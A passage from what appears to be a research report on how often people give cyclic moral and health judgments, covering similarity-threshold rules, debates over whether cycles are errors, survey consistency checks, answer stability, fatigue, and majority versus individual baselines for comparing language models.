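| 7 | 10 million | 3 |

Suppose a respondent treats pain levels up to 2 points apart as similar. If two outcomes have similar pain levels, the respondent judges the one with more people worse. Otherwise, they judge the one with more severe pain worse. They then judge outcome 3 worse than outcome 1 and outcome 5 worse than outcome 3, but outcome 1 worse than outcome 5.

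A triple forms a cycle whenever its two shorter comparisons go by numbers and its longest goes by severity. There are two ways for this to happen:

- The outer outcomes are three places apart, as in 1, 2, 4 or 1, 3, 4. There are four possible pairs of outer outcomes and two possible middle outcomes for each, which gives 8 triples.
- The outer outcomes are four places apart and the third is halfway between them, as in 1, 3, 5. There are 3 such triples.

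The respondent therefore gives cyclic answers on 11 of the 35 triples (31%) without making any mistakes, which is more than the 25% expected from coin flips. If the respondent treated only neighbouring outcomes as similar, only the five triples of consecutive outcomes would be cyclic, a rate of 14%. The same reasoning gives the figures for other thresholds.

| Largest difference in pain treated as similar | Cyclic triples out of 35 | Cycle rate |
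|---|---|---|
| 0 (always goes by severity) | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 5 | 14% |
| 2 | 11 | 31% |
| 3 | 14 | 40% |
| 4 | 11 | 31% |
| 5 | 5 | 14% |
| 6 (always goes by numbers) | 0 | 0% |

A threshold of 3 produces the most cycles possible with seven items. The two respondents who never give a cycle hold opposite and rather extreme views. One would judge 10 people in severe pain worse than 10 million in mild pain, and the other would always judge the larger group worse. A language model that simply picks the larger group would also give no cycles, while a person who cares about both severity and numbers might give more cycles than someone who answers by flipping a coin.

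The rate of cycles also depends on which outcomes the researcher chooses, even for the same respondent. Someone with a threshold of 2 never gives a cycle on outcomes 1, 4 and 7, because they decide every comparison by severity, but they always give one on outcomes 1, 3 and 5. A study that samples harms at random from a wide range will mostly contain triples like the first, and a study designed to test the spectrum argument will contain many like the second.

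The human average then depends on how many people use a threshold and how large it is. If 40% of people followed the rule and everyone else was perfectly consistent, the average cycle rate on these seven outcomes would be 12.6% with a threshold of 2 and 5.7% with a threshold of 1.

The direction of the cycles helps to distinguish such a rule from guessing. In all 11 of their cycles, the respondent with a threshold of 2 chooses the larger group at the short steps and the graver harm at the long one. Someone who flips a coin produces cycles in each direction about equally often. A study that compares a model with people on a spectrum sequence should therefore report the direction of the cycles as well as their rate.

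### Are these cycles mistakes?

The economist Robin Hanson argues that we should always attribute moral cycles to error. In *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias about Temkin's book, he compares moral intuitions to reports of alien spaceships. If one in a million people watching the sky wrongly thinks they see a spaceship, their reports can't tell us whether one in a billion really does see one. Moral intuitions vary greatly with culture, timing and wording, so Hanson thinks error alone would produce about as many cycles as we observe. Since most intuitions are transitive, he thinks a mistake is the best explanation of any particular cycle.

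Hanson cites no data for either the error rate or the cycle rate. The gamble studies give his argument some support, because most cycles in a single pass did not recur. But the argument works best for triples picked at random, and his examples are charities, foods and movies. In a spectrum sequence, a simple rule predicts which triples will be cyclic and in which direction, and independent slips don't usually produce that pattern.

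Voorhoeve and colleagues think the cycles in their study are mistakes, even though they are predictable. Their participants mostly helped the worse off when the options were clearly different, but many stopped doing so when the differences looked small, and the resulting choices fit no standard theory of justice. Voorhoeve and Binmore add that when Tversky told his participants their choices were intransitive, the participants typically thought they had made a mistake somewhere.

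To correct such a mistake in Quinn's puzzle, Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest comparing each setting with the starting point and asking how much money would make up for the difference. This gives every setting a number, which produces a ranking whatever the person's values are, so the method can't show that those values were transitive to begin with. They recommend repeating it from a different starting point and checking the result against direct comparisons of settings that are far apart. If the rankings agreed, that would be evidence for the error view. Voorhoeve and Binmore concede that someone who knows about the problem may still feel drawn to the same cyclic choices.

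The opposite view is that cycles can be a reasonable response to several values at once. Temkin says they arise because an outcome's value can depend on what we compare it with. A could then be better than B, and B better than C, without A having to be better than C. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, shows that cycles can arise even if every outcome keeps the same value in all comparisons. In his example, three people will all get the same snack, and the numbers show how good each snack is for each person.

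| | Apples | Bananas | Cherries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Betty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chico | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 3 |

Adding up the numbers ranks apples first, then bananas, then cherries. But if one outcome is better than another whenever it is better for most people, the same numbers produce a cycle. Apples beat bananas (for Alan and Chico), bananas beat cherries (for Alan and Betty), and cherries beat apples (for Betty and Chico). One can apply the same rule to one person's judgment by replacing the three people with three values, such as preventing death, preventing pain and being fair. The marble gambles produce a cycle in the same way, with colours in place of people.

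Muñoz doesn't think majority rule is a good way to combine values, because it ignores how large the differences are. It would put cherries above apples even if apples were a million times better for Alan. He leaves open whether a more sensible rule could also produce cycles. One candidate comes from Temkin's experience of furnishing a house. A fireplace seemed worth $800 and a better one another $300, but $1,100 seemed too much to pay for any fireplace. Choosing by cost when the costs differ greatly, and by comfort otherwise, would give these answers. But this rule is very close to the similarity heuristic, so the pattern that Voorhoeve and colleagues regard as a bias could, on this view, reflect how much each value matters in a given comparison.

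Muñoz therefore shows that cyclic judgments are coherent, but not that people's cycles are reasonable. Cycles in the health-care experiment are hard to defend, because the larger group had neither the sicker patients nor the greater total gain. In a spectrum sequence like the one with seven levels of pain, the number of people and the severity of their pain both provide serious reasons, so it is much less obvious which answer a cyclic respondent should withdraw.

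Hájek and Rabinowicz offer a way to respect these intuitions without saying that "better than" is cyclic. On their view, some outcomes in the sequence are only "almost better" than the ones before them, and this weaker relation allows cycles. They apply the idea to an argument about populations but think it could also work for other spectrum arguments. In a forced-choice survey, a researcher would record "almost better" as a strict preference and might count a cycle that the respondent doesn't fully endorse.

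## Transitivity and dominance failures in health and life-saving surveys

Health economists also ask people to weigh harms against each other, usually to help a health service decide what to pay for. Cyclic answers are a practical problem because a cost-effectiveness calculation needs one value for each state of health. About half of health economists' choice surveys include a consistency check.

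### How the surveys work

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between options described by the same few attributes. In a typical one, described in *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening*, participants chose between two screening tests for bowel cancer that differed in up to six attributes, such as how many people per 1,000 would die of the cancer and how many would suffer complications. Each participant made eight of these choices, and the researchers used everyone's answers to estimate how much weight people give to each attribute. A ninth pair, in which one test was clearly better, served as a check. Choosing the worse option in such a pair is a dominance failure.

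In a person trade-off, respondents answer with a number. For example, Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Trading people versus trading time*, asked how many cures of moderate leg pain would be as good as curing 100 patients of severe shortness of breath. A respondent who says 400 treats one cure of shortness of breath as worth four cures of leg pain.

### A direct test of transitivity

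Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, gave 98 economics students at the University of Kiel two sets of three health prospects. The students compared every pair within a set once. The first set was:

| Option | Risk of immediate death | Years of life for survivors | Days with migraine per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 15 | 1 |
| B | 33% | 20 | 0 |
| C | 13% | 30 | 2 |

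Someone who picks whichever option is better on more attributes will give cyclic answers, because B beats A on years and migraine, C beats B on risk and years, and A beats C on risk and migraine. The second set had the same structure. Students answered half the questions at the start of a class and half at the end, so they couldn't compare their answers.

Six students gave a cycle on the first set and eight on the second, for a total of 14 cycles in 196 triples (7.1%). Only 3 of the 14 ran in the direction we would expect if students chose by counting attributes. Butler and Pogrebna also found the reverse cycle more often in their lotteries.

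Many earlier studies concluded that cycles were genuine if one direction was much more common than the other. Schmidt and Stolpe explain why this can mislead, using a 1998 study by Starmer and Sugden in which 10 of 90 people gave one cycle and 3 gave the reverse. Each cycle is one mistake away from three of the six possible rankings. In that study, 59 people gave rankings one mistake away from the more common cycle, and 18 gave rankings one mistake away from the other. Random error alone could therefore produce an imbalance of about that size.

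To avoid this problem, Schmidt and Stolpe first tested their options on 40 other students and adjusted them until the two groups of rankings were about equally common. In the main study, the groups had 52 and 40 students for the first set of options, and 47 and 43 for the second. When the groups are about equal, random error should produce both cycles about equally often. The cycles split 5 to 1 and 6 to 2, and neither split was significantly uneven. Schmidt and Stolpe concluded that violations of transitivity were neither substantial nor systematic.

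This method tests for systematic cycles but doesn't give an error-corrected rate. An error rate of just under 8% on every pair would account for all 14 cycles, but the students answered each question only once, so their error rate is unknown. The study also couldn't rule out that 3% of people have cyclic preferences, since that would be only about three students. The cycles from the two sets combined split 11 to 3, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. This is a weak hint of a systematic cycle, and the slight imbalance in the rankings weakens it further.

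The raw rate of 7% is also close to the 8% and 9% that Birnbaum's large studies found when people went through the gambles once. The Kiel students were therefore not obviously more consistent about health than other people are about money.

### How often respondents fail the built-in checks

Few discrete choice experiments test transitivity. *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data* (Johnson, Yang and Reed, 2019) collected results from 55 data sets, only three of which included a transitivity test. Nobody failed it, but three data sets are too few to establish a general rate. Transitivity tests are probably rare because they require all three pairs from the same three options, whereas a choice experiment usually covers as many options as possible. The bowel cancer survey's six attributes had three levels each, which allows 729 possible screening tests, so a participant's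 eight pairs would rarely include all three pairs from any three of them.

Dominance checks are much more common. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 experiments published in 2015 and found a dominance check in 28. In the 14 studies whose authors supplied data, between 0% and 21% of respondents failed. Only one study had a rate above 10%, and its supposedly better option wasn't better in every respect. Two other surveys had similarly low rates. *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda* found that between 3% and 8% of students in each of four professions failed, and *Patient preferences for maintenance therapy in Crohn's disease* found that no patient failed either of its two checks.

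Johnson and colleagues found that people failed repeated questions more often than any other type of check. In *Treatment preferences of adults and adolescents with alopecia areata*, a survey about a hair-loss disease, 22% of both adults and adolescents failed the repeated-question check, while 11% of adults and 4% of adolescents failed the dominance check. In *Task Shifting, eHealth and Shared Decision‐Making*, a survey of 4,745 Swiss adults about primary care, the consistency test had a failure rate of 26%.

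Rates also depend on whether researchers count answers or people. Someone with a 5% chance of making a mistake on each of 10 checks has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Ryan and Bate (2001), in *Testing the assumptions of rationality, continuity and symmetry*, found that over 30% of respondents gave at least one "irrational" answer. This is a share of people, so it isn't comparable to the share of triples that form a cycle.

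### What a dominance failure shows

Most researchers include a dominance check to test whether people understood the questions and paid attention. But some failures have other causes. Tervonen and colleagues point out that a respondent may take a high price as a sign of good care, and so choose an option that the survey counts as worse. In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) questioned the 34 of their 201 respondents who had failed a validity check. About 40% of those 34 gave reasons other than inattention or a mental shortcut.

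Even careful respondents should fail sometimes. Tervonen and colleagues calculated how often, using a logit model, which assigns each option a value and adds random noise. If the better option's value is higher by d, the model predicts that people choose the worse one with probability

1 / (1 + eᵈ)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. This gives 27% for d = 1, 12% for d = 2 and 5% for d = 3. In 7 of the 14 studies, significantly fewer people failed than the model predicted, and in only 2 did significantly more fail. One likely reason is that the model assumes the same amount of noise in every choice, although people make fewer mistakes when one option is better in every respect.

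The failure rate on a dominance check is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate on harder pairs. If the Kiel students had an error rate of 5%, a typical dominance failure rate, noise would produce a cycle rate of just under 5%, and some of the observed 7% would look genuine. Halving the 22% failure rate on the repeated-question check in the hair-loss survey gives an error rate of 11%, which would more than explain the cycles. Neither error rate comes from the Kiel questions, but they show how much the conclusion depends on which check is used to estimate the error rate.

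Passing a dominance check is also no evidence of transitivity. Someone who follows the similarity heuristic will pass every dominance check, because the heuristic's first step is to pick the better option in such a pair. They can still give cyclic answers, as many people did in the experiment on health-care priorities. The same is true of someone who chooses by counting attributes. The check can still catch people who answer at random.

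### People who decide on one attribute

Some respondents seem to consider only one attribute. Researchers call this "attribute dominance", which is unrelated to dominance failures. It applied to 9.6% of the Crohn's disease patients. In the hair-loss survey, it applied to 6% of adults and 32% of adolescents, who mostly chose whichever treatment offered hair on most or all of the scalp.

These people pass a transitivity test automatically, because one attribute is enough to rank the options. Someone who looks only at the risk of death would rank the first set of Kiel options A, C, B. If two of the three options had the same risk, this person could choose between them by coin flip without giving a cycle, because the third option would either beat both or lose to both. A cycle would be possible only if all three had the same risk.

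People can therefore look more consistent on average because some of them aren't making trade-offs. If 32% of respondents decide on one attribute and never give cycles, and the others give cycles on 10% of triples, the average is 6.8%. A researcher who wants to know how consistently people trade one harm against another should report the two groups separately, and make the same distinction when testing a language model.

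The groups are hard to tell apart, though. Someone who cares a great deal about survival may consider the other attributes and still choose the safer option every time because they never make up for the extra risk. MacDonald and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the groups in a survey with 12 main choices. Depending on the attribute, a person had to choose the option that was better on it in 8 to 10 choices before the model estimated a 50% chance that they were deciding on that attribute alone.

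### Do person trade-offs multiply along a chain?

Person trade-offs allow a stricter test of transitivity than rankings do. If saving 1 person in state A is as good as saving 10 in state B, and saving 1 in state B is as good as saving 10 in state C, then saving 1 in state A should be as good as saving 100 in state C. Health economists call this multiplicative or cardinal transitivity.

Dolan and Tsuchiya (2003), in *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, tested transitivity with 130 people from York. Participants imagined five groups of patients, aged 5, 20, 35, 55 and 70, who would all die within days. They ranked the groups by priority for another five years of life. They then compared their first, third and fifth choices in pairs. For each pair, they said how many patients in the preferred group would be as valuable as 100 in the other group (1,000 for half the sample).

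In one version, participants judged on average that 100 fifth-ranked patients were worth 59 third-ranked ones, and that 100 third-ranked patients were worth 52 first-ranked ones. Multiplying these ratios implies that 100 fifth-ranked patients are worth about 31 first-ranked ones (0.59 × 0.52 × 100), but the average answer was 43.

The table shows how many first-ranked patients were worth 100 fifth-ranked ones in each of the four versions. The prediction comes from multiplying each person's other two answers and then averaging the products, so it differs slightly from the calculation above. The last three columns leave out people whose answers contradicted their own ranking, for instance by giving up more fifth-ranked patients to help third-ranked ones than to help first-ranked ones.

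| Starting number | Position of the first-versus-fifth question | Actual | Predicted | People excluded | Actual after exclusion | Predicted after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | First | 43 | 33 | 31% | 33 | 33 |
| 100 | Second | 31 | 34 | 10% | 28 | 35 |
| 1,000 | First | 37 | 25 | 41% | 27 | 28 |
| 1,000 | Second | 36 | 24 | 28% | 25 | 24 |

After these exclusions, the average answer did not differ significantly from the prediction in any of the four versions. Dolan and Tsuchiya suggest that chain consistency may hold on average for people whose rankings are in order. But in three of the versions, about three quarters of the remaining participants gave a higher number than their other answers predicted. The averages agree with the prediction because larger errors in the other direction cancel these out, so we can infer little about individuals from the agreement.

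Other studies found the same problem. Dolan and Tsuchiya report that in a 1996 study by Peter Ubel and colleagues, about 75% of respondents departed from the prediction in this direction. In *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses* (2004), Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues asked master's students to compare every pair among four chronic conditions and one fatal one. They analysed only the 39 students who were willing to make trade-offs and had ranked the conditions consistently, and none of these students met even a minimum standard of chain consistency.

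These failures are inconsistencies in how strongly people prefer one group to another, not cycles. The average participant in York put the first-ranked group above the third, the third above the fifth, and the first above the fifth. The numbers conflict only if a ratio that holds for 100 patients also holds for 59. Nobody asked participants how many first-ranked patients are worth 59 third-ranked ones, and an answer of 43 would make all three judgments consistent.

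People may have a reason not to keep the ratio constant. Letting 100 patients die to save 31 means 69 fewer survivors, and someone who favours the young can still find that too many. Damschroder and colleagues asked people to think aloud while choosing between saving previously healthy patients and saving patients with paraplegia. When answering the person trade-off, 68% mentioned principles other than getting the most benefit, such as the equal value of every life. Only 5% did so when comparing years of life in the two conditions.

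A chain failure rate near 100% therefore can't serve as a human baseline for cycles. It would be a fair baseline for a model that answered the same person trade-offs, because a model's numbers may also fail to multiply consistently along a chain even when its ranking has no cycles.

### How exclusions lower the published human rate

Tervonen and colleagues reviewed 28 studies with a dominance check. In 46% of them, researchers excluded people at least partly for failing it. Ten of the 28 tested whether exclusions changed the results, and none found that they did. But those results were estimates of how much weight people give each attribute. Cycle rates are more sensitive to exclusions, because random answers push them towards 25%.

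Suppose 10% of respondents guess every answer, while the other 90% answer carefully but give cyclic answers on 5% of triples through random error. The careful respondents fail a dominance check 2% of the time and answer a repeated question differently 10% of the time. The guessers do each of these half the time.

| People excluded for failing | Share excluded | Cycle rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|
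| Nobody excluded | 0% | 7.0% |
| One dominance check | 7% | 6.1% |
| One repeated question | 14% | 6.2% |
| Either of two dominance checks | 11% | 5.6% |
| Any of these three checks | 21% | 5.3% |

The repeated question excludes twice as many people as the single dominance check but doesn't lower the cycle rate any further, because most of the people it removes are careful respondents who made one mistake. In *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, Jonker, Roudijk and Maas tested both types of check in four new data sets and concluded that they are unreliable for screening. A measure of how well a statistical model predicts each person's choices worked considerably better in nearly every case.

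Excluding people for failing a transitivity check would be circular, because it removes the answers that the rate is supposed to include. Even the milder exclusion rule in York removed 36 of 130 people, or 28%.

Exclusions can also change whom the human rate describes. In York, 40% of people aged 65 or over contradicted their own ranking, compared with 17% of those aged 16 to 34, so the exclusions left a younger sample for a question about whether to favour the young. In the Swiss survey, people with low education and low health literacy failed more often, and the researchers kept everyone so that the sample would still represent the population. Ryan and Bate found no significant differences between people who failed and people who passed, but the Swiss result deserves more weight because it comes from a very large sample. Lancsar and Louviere (2006) also warn in *Deleting 'irrational' responses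 from discrete choice experiments* that exclusions can remove valid preferences.

The rate before exclusions is the better estimate of how consistent the public is. The rate after exclusions is better for comparing a model with attentive people, provided the model has to pass the same checks. In the example above, a model with a cycle rate of 6% would be more consistent than the full sample but less consistent than the people who passed all three checks.

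## How often people change their moral answers, and what fatigue adds

When researchers repeat a moral question after a few minutes, days or weeks, some people change their answer, even careful respondents. Researchers can use the frequency of these changes to estimate how many cycles to expect from random error alone.

### Repeated choices between kidney patients

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten online sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, the patients could differ in how many years of life they would gain, how many elderly dependents they had, how long they had waited, how much they could work afterwards and how obese they were.

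Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled. Three were easy, and over 99% of answers favoured the same patient. The other three were contested, and the more popular patient received between 53% and 72% of answers.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability, the share of a person's answers to a pair that matched their most common answer to it. Among the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers, average stability was 99% or more on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% on the contested ones. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

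A stability of 86% implies a flip rate higher than 14%. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 has a stability of 80%, but two of their 10 answers chosen at random will differ 36% of the time (16 of the 45 possible combinations). Assuming everyone answered each pair 20 times, the averages and the spread between people imply a flip rate of about 18% to 21% on the contested pairs and 1% to 2% on the easy ones.

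Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with eight features, including past violent crimes and alcohol consumption. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, which corresponds to flip rates of roughly 11% to 32%. Their answers were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

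Both studies combined repetitions from the same session with repetitions from different days. But people can change their answers within a single survey. In the hair-loss survey described earlier, 22% of respondents failed the repeated-question check.

Carelessness probably explains few of the changes. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice, and participants went back less than 2% of the time. On the contested pairs, participants took a median of 8 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice, compared with 6 seconds for their other answers.

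How close the decision was for each person mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave to each feature. On the contested pairs, people were more consistent when their own weights favored one patient more strongly. A pair can therefore divide the public without being hard for a particular person. Individual stability on these pairs ranged from 50% to 100%.

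### Judgments repeated after a week or longer

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) studied six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can cause one person's death to save five others. In one, a bystander can push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railway car. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then rated it again 6 to 8 days later. The analysis covered 288 people for these two rounds and 241 for a third round, held another 6 to 8 days later.

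On average, 14% of people switched sides between the first two rounds and 12% between the last two. Between the first two, the rate ranged from 8% for the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20% for the one about a visitor who could divert poisonous gas. Another 11% moved to or from the midpoint of the scale, labelled "Neither". If these people had been forced to pick a side each time and half of them had switched, the overall rate would have been nearly 20%.

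Some people may have changed their answers for good reasons, and those changes should usually last. Rehren investigated this in his master's thesis at Duke University, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020). He found, however, that among the 241 people who completed all three rounds, the odds of switching sides were 7.6 times higher for those who had already switched once.

Random error would produce a similar pattern. If someone with a fixed preference gives two different answers, one of them is a mistake, and it is equally likely to be either. So half the time, the third answer will differ from the second, whatever the error rate. Rehren's odds imply that roughly 40% of those who switched did so again, so most of the switches look like noise, though some may be lasting changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked people whether thinking about the dilemmas or discussing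 them had changed their minds. Those who said yes accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

Rehren also reanalysed data from 127 people who had rated general moral statements three times. Depending on which of five moral foundations the statements concerned, an average of 13% to 20% of people switched sides over the first two and a half years, and 10% to 15% over the following year. These rates are close to those for the dilemmas after a week. The comparison is loose because the questions were different, but if people switched because their views gradually changed, many more should have switched over two and a half years than over a week.

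### From flips to cycles

Converting these figures into noise-implied cycle rates assumes, as before, that errors are independent and preferences stay the same. The table also assumes the three pairs in a triple are equally hard, so each cycle rate is half the flip rate.

| Study and questions | People | Time between answers | Flip rate | Noise-implied cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, easy pairs | 52 | Minutes to two weeks | 1–2% | 1% or less |
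| Boerstler and colleagues, contested pairs | 52 | Minutes to two weeks | 18–21% | 9–11% |
| Keswani and colleagues, steadiest to least steady pair | 404 | Minutes to two weeks | 11–32% | 6–16% |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, dilemmas, first interval | 288 | About a week | 14% (8–20%) | 7% (4–10%) |
| Same study, second interval | 241 | About a week | 12% (6–17%) | 6% (3–9%) |
| Rehren, moral statements | 127 | One to two and a half years | 10–20% | 5–10% |

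The dilemmas and statements don't form triples, so the last three rows show what three equally unstable pairs would give.

People with fully transitive preferences could therefore give cyclic answers on about 10% of triples if every pair were contested. That is slightly more than the raw rates of 7% to 9% in the Kiel students' health choices and Birnbaum's large gamble studies.

Most triples include at least one easy pair, though, which lowers the cycle rate considerably. If the error rate is 13% on each of the two contested neighbouring pairs and 1% on the easy outer pair, the full formula gives a cycle rate of 2.4%, while halving the average flip rate gives 8%. Stability averaged 93% across Boerstler and colleagues' six repeated pairs, which implies a cycle rate of about 6%. That rate is too high for a triple of easy pairs and too low for a triple of contested ones.

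The people in these samples probably gave steadier answers than the general public would. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people for their larger study but analysed only the 52 who kept going for at least half of it. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed three or more sessions.

### What happens during a long survey

Tired respondents make more mistakes. Economists often describe this by adding a scale, s, to the logit model from the previous section. A person then chooses the worse option with probability

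1 / (1 + e^(sd))

where d is again the difference in value between the options. The larger the scale, the more consistently the person chooses. As Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) explain in *Not bored yet*, boredom or fatigue lowers the scale. If the error rate on a pair is 10%, a 21% fall in the scale raises it to 15%.

If fatigue raises the error rate from 10% to 15%, the cycle rate expected from noise alone on three equally hard pairs rises from 9% to about 13%. With seven harms, the average rises from 3.2 cycles to 4.5. A model with a 10% cycle rate would then look worse than fresh respondents but better than tired ones. If the error rate rose steadily from 10% to 15% during a survey with randomly ordered questions, the average cycle rate would be about 11%.

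The same fall in scale would raise the error rate from 20% to 25% on a hard pair, and from 5% to 9% on an easy pair, nearly doubling it. In the earlier example, with error rates of 20% on the neighbouring pairs and 5% on the outer pair, the cycle rate would rise from 7% to 11%.

Choice surveys on other subjects give mixed evidence about how error changes as people answer more questions. Hess and colleagues discuss a study by Caussade and others in which people became more consistent over about the first nine choices and less consistent after that. Savage and Waldman, in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, compared mail and online surveys about high-speed internet service. The mail answers stayed equally consistent throughout, but the online answers declined in quality. Hess and colleagues concluded that concerns about fatigue may be overstated.

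The online result is the most relevant to recent moral studies, which mostly recruit online. But it comes from choices between internet services. When lives are at stake, people may answer more carefully, or they may find those questions more tiring.

Learning has the opposite effect to fatigue. People may need several questions to understand the format and decide how much each attribute matters to them. If their error rate falls at first and then rises, a researcher who compares only the two halves of a survey may find no difference. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) add in *Learning and fatigue effects revisited* that learning and fatigue can change people's preferences as well as the amount of error.

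In Keswani and colleagues' study, the half of participants with the steadier answers tended to simplify their decisions in later sessions by relying on fewer features. The researchers could not tell whether these participants were tired or had worked out what they cared about.

People may settle on a rule with no moral content. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), participants repeatedly chose which of two groups of hostages to save. Both groups were the same size, but pictures of dice showed them spread over different numbers of spots. In the first experiment, 44 participants received no feedback. How often they chose the die with more spots in their first 30 choices correlated strongly (0.88) with how often they did so in the next 20. This suggests many people adopted a rule and kept to it, although the correlation can't show when they adopted it.

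Adopting a rule midway makes a person's later answers more consistent with one another, but it can create cycles with the earlier ones. Suppose someone starts by weighing everything and judges x worse than y. They then decide to go only by the number of victims, and judge y worse than z and z worse than x. The three answers form a cycle, even though each matched the person's view at the time. The noise-implied cycle rate doesn't apply here because it assumes that preferences stay the same.

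When people repeat answers they remember, a large part of the noise can be hidden. Suppose the true error rate is 10%, which gives a flip rate of 18% and a cycle rate of 9%. If people remember and repeat their first answer to a third of the pairs, the flip rate falls to 12%, and the estimated cycle rate due to noise falls to 6%. The first set of answers still contains cycles on 9% of triples, so a third of these cycles would wrongly look like evidence of cyclic preferences.

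### How to keep human noise measurable

Researchers should repeat pairs from the triples they are testing, and include easy pairs as well as contested ones. Seven harms form 21 pairs, so two rounds take 42 questions. Keswani and colleagues' participants took about 22 minutes to answer 60 questions, and at that pace 42 would take about 15 minutes. Asking every pair twice also lets researchers check whether the same cycles recur.

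These repetitions measure a group's noise much better than one person's. If the true flip rate is 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points for one person who repeats 21 pairs. For 100 people who each do this, it is about 2 points, or somewhat more if some people are much steadier than others.

The spacing of repetitions also matters. Researchers can make an earlier answer harder to remember by asking other questions in between, swapping the positions of the two harms and changing irrelevant details. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, for example, gave the characters new names in the second round.

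Repeating some pairs in the same session and others a week later gives two estimates of the noise in people's answers. The same-session flip rate is more relevant to cycles within a session, because those depend on errors made in that session, but it may be too low because people can remember their earlier answers. Memory has less effect on the flip rate after a week, but that rate may be too high because some people will have changed their minds. The true amount of noise probably lies between the two.

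To detect fatigue, researchers can give each person the questions in a different random order, then repeat some pairs within the first part of the survey and others within the last part. Changing answers to repeated pairs more often in the last part would suggest that people were getting tired. Splitting a long survey into several sessions reduces fatigue but gives people more time to change their minds or drop out.

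Every session needs its own attention check. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong included a scenario that looked like another dilemma but ended by telling participants which answer to select. In the first round, 67 of 461 people (15%) failed. Of the 356 who passed and came back a week later, 68 (19%) failed the next check.

Response times are a poor substitute for these checks. When Boerstler and colleagues kept only answers that took at least 9 seconds, average stability across the six repeated pairs was 92%, compared with 93% for all answers.

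## One person or the majority as the comparison for one model

A researcher with answers from many people can calculate a cycle rate for each person, or take the more popular answer to every pair and count the cycles in those majority answers. A model may seem more cyclic than people on one measure and about the same on the other.

### How the two baselines can disagree

Suppose three people rank three harms from worst to least bad. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. None of them gives a cycle, but the majority answers form one, because two of the three judge A worse than B, two judge B worse than C, and two judge C worse than A. This is known as Condorcet's paradox.

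The reverse can also happen. In the next group, six of the seven people give cyclic answers, three in each direction.

| People | A or B worse? | B or C worse? | A or C worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 1 | A | B | A |
| Majority | A (4 to 3) | B (4 to 3) | A (4 to 3) |

The votes of people with opposite cycles cancel out, so the one consistent person decides every pair. The majority ranks the harms A, B, C, although almost nobody in the group has a consistent ranking.

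A model that gave a cycle on these harms would be less consistent than every person in the first group, but as consistent as that group's majority. A model that ranked the harms in the order A, B, C would be more consistent than six of the seven people in the second group, but no more consistent than that group's majority.

Majorities also remove random error. Suppose everyone has the same ranking and an error rate of 20% on every pair. Each person then gives cyclic answers on 16% of triples. The majority of five such people is wrong on 5.8% of pairs and gives cyclic answers on 5.5% of triples. With 25 people, the majority gives cyclic answers on fewer than 0.1% of triples. If a researcher compares a model's single answers with the majority answers of a large sample, only the model's answers will contain much random error.

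### How often majority answers form a cycle

If three people each ranked three harms at random, the majority's answers would form a cycle 5.6% of the time. There are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings. A cycle needs at least two votes on each of the three pairs, or six votes in total. One person's ranking can agree with at most two of the cycle's three answers, so each person must agree with exactly two, and each must disagree on a different pair. This happens when the three people hold the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, which can be assigned to them in six ways. The reverse cycle can occur in six more ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle.

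The rate rises to 8.7% for 101 people. In very large groups, it approaches

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%

The 1/4 is the rate of cycles that coin flips would produce. The second term appears because the three majorities aren't independent. Someone who ranks A worse than B and B worse than C must also rank A worse than C. With seven harms and a large group, random rankings would produce majority cycles in about 3 of the 35 triples.

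Real groups usually do much better because their members agree about a lot. If more than half the group puts the same harm first, that harm wins every majority comparison and can't be part of a cycle. For example, in the study of 28 people who compared moral violations, most people agreed on which violation was worst and which was least bad, so at most 10 of the 35 triples could form a majority cycle.

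Majority cycles are also impossible among an odd number of people if the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The options for ending a war come close to this, since they range from sparing every civilian to saving every soldier. Harms that differ in kind don't lie along a line, so majority cycles are more plausible among them.

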